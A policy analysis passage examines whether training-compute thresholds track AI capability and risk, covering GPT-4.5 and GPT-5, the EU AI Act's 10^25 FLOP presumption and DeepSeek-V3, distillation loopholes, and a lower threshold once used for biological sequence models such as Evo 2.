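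A smaller model also writes faster on the same hardware, since the chip has fewer weights to read for each token. A reasoning model writes more tokens, which offsets some of the time saved. If a model is five times as fast but writes six times as many tokens, the customer waits longer for the complete answer.

About six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. Tmychow notes that OpenAI's launch video had shown GPT-4.5 doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much. Still, Epoch is unsure how much serving costs influenced the design of GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training text. If so, the training compute counted for GPT-5 omits computation that contributed to it, and the difference in compute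 from GPT-4.5 is smaller than it appears.

### Had scaling stopped working?

Many people took GPT-4.5, a huge model with disappointing results, as a sign that adding compute had stopped helping. Lockwood called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". OpenAI's staff gave this view some support when they said that data had begun to limit some aspects of the model more than compute did.

Tmychow tested the idea with the Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so its methods probably changed little across them. Their scores are therefore fairly good evidence of what more pre-training does. Tmychow fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming OpenAI had used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve.

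This is reasonable evidence that pre-training still produced the expected gains, but not proof. The compute figure is an assumption, and the curve is extrapolated well beyond the largest Llama model. If GPT-4.5 took less compute than tmychow assumed, it did even better for its compute, and if it took 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, it did somewhat less well. OpenAI's post-training also differed from Meta's, and nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-4.5's base model.

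GPT-4.5 could be on the scaling trend and still disappoint customers, because they compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which had improved through methods that used less compute, rather than with the original GPT-4. According to tmychow, mid-2024 models were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least as well.

Developers also lacked the chips for another hundredfold increase. For Transformer's article, You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve ChatGPT's users and run experiments, and You thought tying up so many for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible". Transformer's article isn't fully independent support for Epoch's explanation, because its author had copy-edited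 Epoch's report and relied on it.

### The final run and everything before it

Epoch AI compares only the compute of the final training runs. Developers also run many experiments to test methods and data, and most of these never become part of a product. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports about documents shown to investors. Epoch's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips, training duration and hourly price imply that the final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3 to 24% of that total, and most of the rest went on experiments.

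This spending rose to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI cites. Epoch therefore thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, counting experiments. An analyst who tracked only final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI's use of compute fell in 2025, even though its whole research budget was projected to rise by 80%.

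The budget figures are rough. The 2024 figure includes a forecast for the last months of the year and Epoch's assumption about how OpenAI spread some costs over time. The figures are also in dollars and cover all of OpenAI's research, including its video models, so GPT-5's share is unknown. Even so, they are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI had found a way to progress without much compute. The company had moved compute from one large run to many smaller ones, and a rival trying to discover the same methods independently would have had to pay for experiments too.

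However, total spending doesn't guarantee good methods. Transformer reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training than any model before it but was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. CSET researcher Andrew Lohn suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and said it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company used these chips for pre-training, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026).

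No published estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP seems to exist, and the same is true of its main rivals from 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that the run lasted between 90 and 120 days, but does not name a source for this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the chips were of the Grace Blackwell type, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If each has a peak speed of 2,500 teraFLOP/s and OpenAI reached 40% utilisation, 90 days gives

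100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^26 FLOP

and 120 days gives about 10^27. That would be roughly four or five times GPT-4.5's compute, but utilisation of 20% would halve the figure, and 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double it. The calculation also leaves out post-training. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is no check on these numbers, because it comes from multiplying the same chips and days by an hourly price.

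Epoch's forecast therefore seems to have been right, and OpenAI had not given up on large pre-training runs. It is still unclear how much the larger run contributed to Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Despite its larger run, Astra lost to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on several tests, according to Infobae. One was SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

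Ranking OpenAI's flagship models by training compute would correctly place Astra above GPT-4, because Astra used perhaps forty times as much compute and the methods had also improved. The same ranking would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which is wrong for programming and science. GPT-5's training compute was probably only a few times smaller than GPT-4.5's, and OpenAI used it in a way that was, for a while, far more productive. An analyst who knew the pre-training and post-training amounts separately could have seen that post-training compute was growing quickly from a tiny base, but would still have had to test the models to learn how much that growth improved their abilities.

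## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the DeepSeek model below it

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable in the world, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of that compute to train. It outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly four times the threshold.

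### What the Act presumes

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, and the developer can try to rebut it.

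In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The models the law targets therefore change over time, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold matters even more for open-weight models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative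 in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. In its notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It can support its argument with test results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts from smaller training runs. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

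For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to act first. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek did not evade them with V3. V3 is of interest because it shows what kind of model a 10^25 FLOP threshold does not cover.

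### What the guidelines count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training without listing what belongs in it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this in. They do not bind courts, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions:

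| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later training by the same developer | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
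| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, to show how much computation generating it can take. AlphaGo Zero produced its training data by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation.

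Developers can estimate total training compute from either the hardware or the model, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves time and money but does not lower its compute total.

The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Above it, the European Commission (2025) expects a model to qualify if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify, and neither does a model that can only transcribe speech. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and two language models in the annex illustrate this. One has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the lower threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million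 parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

### DeepSeek-V3's compute and scores

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The guidelines give this formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the guidelines base the count on the operations the model actually performs, so V3 stays below the threshold.

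The chip-hours in DeepSeek's technical report provide a rough check on the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China under the 2022 export rules. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so 3.3 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of 35%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation relative to the 8-bit peak is 17%. To pass 10^25 FLOP in the same hours, the company would have needed 53% of the 8-bit peak. The chip-hours are consistent with the parameter and token counts, but all of these figures come from DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads the weights can confirm the number of parameters, but not the number of training tokens.

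The table below gives the percentage scores that DeepSeek reported at release. Meta has published Llama's training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI estimates that training each model took more than 10^25 FLOP. SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
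| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 23.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all five tests with about a twelfth of the compute. It beat GPT-4o on four, but answered far fewer questions about obscure facts correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on every test except mathematics.

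DeepSeek could have argued that V3 was not one of the most advanced models, as the Act defines them, since OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, 18 points more than V3. That argument would have been much weaker a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 71.5% on the same test and about the same as o1 in competition mathematics. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold.

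If another company had done that training on V3's public weights, it would probably not have counted as the developer of a new model under EU law. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Several other Chinese developers also released strong open-weight models below the 10^25 threshold in 2025. The compute figures here come from the same formula and the developers' own numbers, and cover only pre-training.

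| Model | Released | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | July 2025 | 32 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Five months earlier, OpenAI had reported 38% for GPT-4.5, whose training run was probably at least thirty times as large. The two companies used different scaffolds, and GPT-4.5 was never strong at programming, so the gap in general ability is surely smaller. Even so, K2 was a very capable programming model, and its pre-training used less than a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

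### How fast compute needs fall

These models could do so much with so little compute partly because developers need less of it every year to reach a given ability. The rate of decline is hard to measure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere compared how well 231 models released since 2012 predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the rate at about fourfold a year in January 2025, and Epoch AI now thinks it may be tenfold or more.

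The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at text prediction, which mostly reflects pre-training. Higher estimates tend to rely on test scores, which also rise when developers choose training data closer to the tests or improve post-training. Heim and Koessler cite research that found post-training improvements worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Distillation also raises the estimates based on scores, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training compute the estimates leave out.

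Comparing two models doesn't show how fast compute needs normally fall. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and outperformed it with a twelfth of the compute. If that were the normal pace, compute needs would fall about 360-fold a year, which nobody believes. Meta used a conventional dense design, partly because it was easier to manage, while DeepSeek used a sparse one, so the gap reflects a difference in design as well as five months of progress. The best test would be to repeat a very large training run with older methods, but Erben and colleagues regard that as prohibitively expensive. They suggest that the authorities might pay for smaller versions of this test.

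The uncertainty matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If compute needs fall threefold a year, then after three years a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

and if they fall tenfold a year, with

10^25 / 10^3 = 10^22 FLOP

The second figure is below even the lower threshold for general-purpose models. It is probably too low as an estimate for general ability, because not all gains on tests carry over to other work. But even the cautious estimate is only about a twenty-seventh of the 10^25 threshold.

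### Distillation

Distillation is the other main reason. The student model can learn from text the teacher generated, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which hold more information per token.

V3 is itself partly a product of distillation. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained it on worked solutions from an early version of R1. The company had tried this on its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, although its answers also became twice as long. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples in this stage of V3's training. If they averaged 5,000 tokens and a model of V3's size wrote them all, generating them took

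2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP

or less than 0.02% of V3's training compute. Even if DeepSeek had thrown away 99 examples for each one it kept, V3's total would have risen by under 2%.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models as well. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though V3's training text, collected from the web, may have included answers written by OpenAI's models. Under the guidelines, the dispute would hardly affect V3's compute count, which excludes the compute OpenAI used to train the teacher model and any compute used to generate publicly accessible text. If DeepSeek had obtained the text privately, it would have to count the compute used to generate it, but it could only guess at the amount because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models.

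The rules produce odd results for small students of large teachers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which a 405-billion-parameter teacher has written. The training takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the writing takes

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

for a total of about 1.5 × 10^24. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the teacher do not appear. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be 8.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If it then published all the generated text, the total would apparently drop back to 7.2 × 10^23, though the model would be exactly the same.

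If the student instead learns from the teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, the teacher must process every token. That takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which seems to count toward the student's total under the Commission's general rule. The 8-billion-parameter student would then be above the threshold, and its developer would have to persuade the Commission that the model isn't one of the most advanced in the world.

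Erben and colleagues would handle some of this differently, counting the compute a teacher model uses when its output depends on the particular model in training, but leaving out synthetic text because developers can reuse it for other models. They acknowledge that this exclusion is in tension with the Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. Like the Commission, they would not count the teacher's own training. They see no reliable way to measure how much of that compute contributed to the student's ability.

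Distillation and falling compute needs both help open-weight developers keep up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, as measured by its Capabilities Index. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The newer estimate may understate the lag because it relies on public tests that developers can prepare for. But if it is roughly right, regulators who examine a new leading model have only a few months before anyone can download a similar one, possibly from a developer below the threshold.

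### Is the threshold a reasonable filter?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. She pointed to small models that outperform larger ones, and to methods that improve results through better data or through more computation while the model runs. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but misjudged what the thresholds were for. The two sides disagree about several steps in the argument from compute to regulation, and DeepSeek-V3 supports each side on some of them.

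Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws to link compute to ability. V3's gains came from a different method, so it supports Hooker's position, as do many smaller examples. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on synthetic data, which used about 2% more compute. But V3 was also much better than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from the same company, and took more than twice the compute, so it doesn't show that compute is irrelevant.

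The link between capability and risk is weaker still, and the two sides disagree less about it than they seem to. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They argue that risk still rises with capability because a more capable model gives more help to people who misuse it, and more people will come to depend on it. Hooker would reply that harm depends on who uses a model and for what. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model.

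Heim and Koessler's best argument is that officials can learn a model's planned compute before training starts, and Hooker's objections don't really address this. But a notification system based on compute gives early warning only of models that exceed the threshold, so knowing V3's planned compute in advance would have led the EU to ignore the model.

They also argue that outsiders can check the compute count, but Erben and colleagues are more doubtful. Officials can compare a developer's hardware figures with its parameter figures, but a developer who falsifies both consistently will pass. Cloud companies could confirm how long a customer used their chips, but about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, and DeepSeek trained V3 in China. Erben and colleagues also recommend investigating models that do unusually well for their reported compute. That check would have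 brought V3 to the Commission's attention, although it cannot distinguish a company with good methods from one that under-reports.

Developers might deliberately stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that less compute means a weaker model. That applies to a company that only cuts its training run, but not to one that distils a stronger model, whose training compute the EU doesn't count, or one that has another firm do part of the post-training. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute rewards designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. There is no sign that DeepSeek designed V3 with the EU threshold in mind, and its shortage of chips already gave it a strong reason to use them efficiently.

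Heim and Koessler's remaining defence is that the threshold is only a first filter, and that a developer's obligations should depend on tests. This works well for models wrongly caught by the filter, since their developers have to notify the Commission and can then contest the presumption. The defence is weaker for models below the threshold that should have been caught, because nobody has to report them. The Commission can designate such a model only once it knows about it, which will usually be after release. If the model is open-weight, the Commission can still impose duties on the developer, but copies of the weights will already be in circulation. V3 and R1 were famous within weeks, so the Commission would have had no trouble finding them, but a less famous model could go unnoticed for longer.

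### Raising the line or lowering it

If the EU keeps compute as the filter, it will have to change the threshold over time. It would have to lower the threshold as methods improve to keep catching models of the same ability, or raise it as developers use more compute to keep catching only the leading models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would rise from 10^25 to about 10^27 FLOP in three years. Over the same period, improving methods would lower a threshold based on fixed ability to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP or less.

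The study for the Joint Research Centre recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. It also considers an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Hooker recommended dynamic thresholds too, along with measures of risk that don't rely on compute alone, so critics and supporters of the threshold agree that a fixed number will become outdated.

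The study's main reason for a higher threshold is that the Commission can't examine every model. On aggressive projections, hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and many would be older or unremarkable. A higher threshold fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models of the day. It also means that a model as capable as the leading models of 2023 will eventually go unsupervised, on the assumption that society will have adapted by then. Heim and Koessler also mention adaptation as a reason to raise thresholds, but they note that cheaper training gives more people access to dangerous abilities.

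The Commission has to amend the threshold when technological change makes it necessary. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP.

The United States chose the higher figure from the start. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month, so the order may never have applied to a released model.

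California revived the 10^26 threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties but doesn't measure what a model can do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from one above the threshold if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have closed part of the gap in the EU's guidelines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

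V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute that the American laws require, so on compute alone it would fall even further below their threshold than below the EU's. A higher threshold can also miss leading American models. Erben and colleagues warned that thresholds would fail if developers stopped enlarging their base models and instead improved them with post-training that used little compute, but in 2025 they saw no evidence of this. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The company has not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but if GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4.5 took more, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger model that followed it.

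## Biological models, specialised data and laboratory skill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a separate threshold for biology. Developers had to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold of 10^26. The biology threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order, but it remains a useful example of an attempt to adapt a compute threshold to a specialised field, where a model's abilities turned out to depend more on its data than on compute.

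### Why biology had a lower threshold

A biological sequence is a molecule written as a string of letters. DNA uses four letters and proteins use twenty. Developers can train a model to predict the letters in these strings, much as they train a language model on text. Scientists use these models to design drugs, enzymes and vaccines, and officials worried that someone might use them to design a more dangerous pathogen.

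The order did not explain the figure of 10^23, but the compute used to train models at the time suggests a reason. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, leading biological models such as Meta's ESM2-15B were trained with 10^22 FLOP or somewhat more. One protein model from China, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6 × 10^23, roughly as much as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of 10^23, but none was close to the general threshold of 10^26, so that threshold alone would have exempted the whole field.

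Smaller models may also deserve attention because they pose a different danger. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that chatbots mainly threaten to lower the skill an attacker needs, while some biological tools could advance science and make deadlier attacks possible. GovAI accepts that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but calls it "an open question" whether the same is true of biological tools.

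The order's wording also left a gap, because a general language model could be trained on a great deal of biological data and still not count as "primarily" biological. Protein and gene databases made up a minority of the training data for Meta's Galactica, a science model trained with more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data without being covered by either threshold.

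Training compute for biological models has grown more slowly in recent years than Epoch AI first estimated, so the threshold would take longer to cover more models. Epoch's first analysis estimated growth of eight- to tenfold a year, which would take a developer from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in about a year. Using a database with more models, Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that this rapid growth had ended around 2021. Epoch AI estimates that compute has since grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialised tools. At those rates, the same increase takes 21 months and nearly three years, respectively.

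### AlphaFold, ESM3 and Evo 2

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates new proteins. Evo 2 analyses and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with Nvidia and released it in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

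The usual formula gives Evo 2's training compute. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Marrogi and McCarty, in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, put Evo 2's training compute at about twice ESM3's and 150 times AlphaFold's. The rough figures below for ESM3 and AlphaFold come from those ratios. The figure for the original Evo comes from applying the formula to its 7 billion parameters and 300 billion letters of training data.

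| Model | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | DNA of bacteria and their viruses | 1.3 × 10^22 | about an eighth |
| AlphaFold | protein structures and sequences | roughly 1.4 × 10^22 | about a seventh |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3 | proteins | roughly 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2 | DNA from all domains of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

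Evo and AlphaFold took similar amounts of compute to train, but Evo generates bacterial DNA and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither can do the other's task because they were trained on different kinds of data. AlphaFold transformed the study of proteins, yet its training compute is well below the threshold.

Compute still matters when the method stays the same. Protein language models have improved greatly with scale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B beats the smaller ESM2-15B on most tests. Compute is only weakly related to capability when the methods differ. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised tools, but the specialised tools do better at particular tasks, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a comparison in which general DNA models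 were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be, though further training might close the gap.

Large models have particular difficulty with viruses. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* compared eight models on 47 sets of laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, models that learn from an alignment of related sequences did about as well as large protein language models.

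Later developers also need less compute, as they do with language models. Six months after AlphaFold 3, an open-source project released Boltz-1, which has comparable abilities and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*.

Epoch AI collected 1,196 biological models and concluded in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" and that the amount and quality of data limit progress more. Epoch has compute estimates for only a small part of the collection, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what is known about the data. Raw sequences are plentiful. In Epoch's earlier analysis, the public stock of protein sequences was about ten times what the leading models had used. Experimental results are scarce, and more compute cannot make up for missing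 measurements. The Protein Data Bank, the main collection of measured protein structures, held about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year, a rate at which it would take eleven years to double.

### What Arc left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is the clearest example of data changing a model's abilities while its compute stays nearly the same. For safety, the developers removed from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria.

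The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that the omission made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties. When the developers tested whether the model could generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the output was "effectively random".

Omitting some viruses from Evo 2's training data can hardly have changed the compute used. Viruses supply about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database. If their share of the available DNA is similar, removing some of them shortens the training data by at most about 2%. A developer who replaces them with the same amount of other DNA uses exactly as much compute as before. Nobody could tell from the compute figure alone, 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, whether Evo 2 works well on human viruses.

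The same model, Evo 2, did very well with bacteriophages. Arc's scientists trained it further on the genomes of one family of these viruses, had it design new ones, and tested 285 of the designs in the laboratory. Sixteen worked: they multiplied and held back the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Researchers hope to use such designs against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Evo 2 also designed bacteriophages better than the original Evo did. Arc attributes that mainly to an improved architecture, but Evo 2 also had about 170 times the compute, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

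*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that dataset composition "shapes capability". It adds that outside analysts can't evaluate what a model has learned from a company's or state's private data. Arc published its training data, so anyone can see what is missing. With a secret dataset, an analyst might know the compute to within a factor of two but not know which organisms the model had learned about.

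The open version of ESM3 was trained without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into such measures. It did not assess how well any of them worked, and it doubts that developers can fully secure a model after releasing its weights.

### Do the most worrying tools use the most compute?

Officials could instead identify dangerous tools by judging what each one does. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried this in their 2025 Global Risk Index. The index rates tools on how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature they are, and how easily people can get them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results for 57 leading tools. The assessors rated 13 Red, for high concern, and another 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case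 review. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues observe in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it finally assessed, so outsiders can't check directly whether these ratings follow compute. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public ranking would also help people who want to misuse the tools. But there are good indirect reasons to think the ratings do not follow compute closely. Compute is not one of the three criteria, and RAND Europe's Sana Zakaria, presenting the work in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), said that many biological design tools need only modest compute and open data.

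The sizes of the models point the same way. Most in Epoch AI's collection have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. For a model with one billion parameters to reach the threshold, its developer would have to train it on

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 letters

or nearly twice as many as Arc used for Evo 2. A tool of ordinary size therefore stays below the threshold whatever it can do. Where Epoch has estimates, biological models range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would separate a handful of very large general models from everything else. It is possible that all 13 Red tools belong to that handful, but it would be surprising, particularly when specialised tools so often do better at particular tasks.

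Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover many more tools, most of them presumably harmless, and still miss a small one trained on unusually revealing data. Epoch AI suspects that compute is an even worse guide to abilities relevant to misuse than to biological ability in general.

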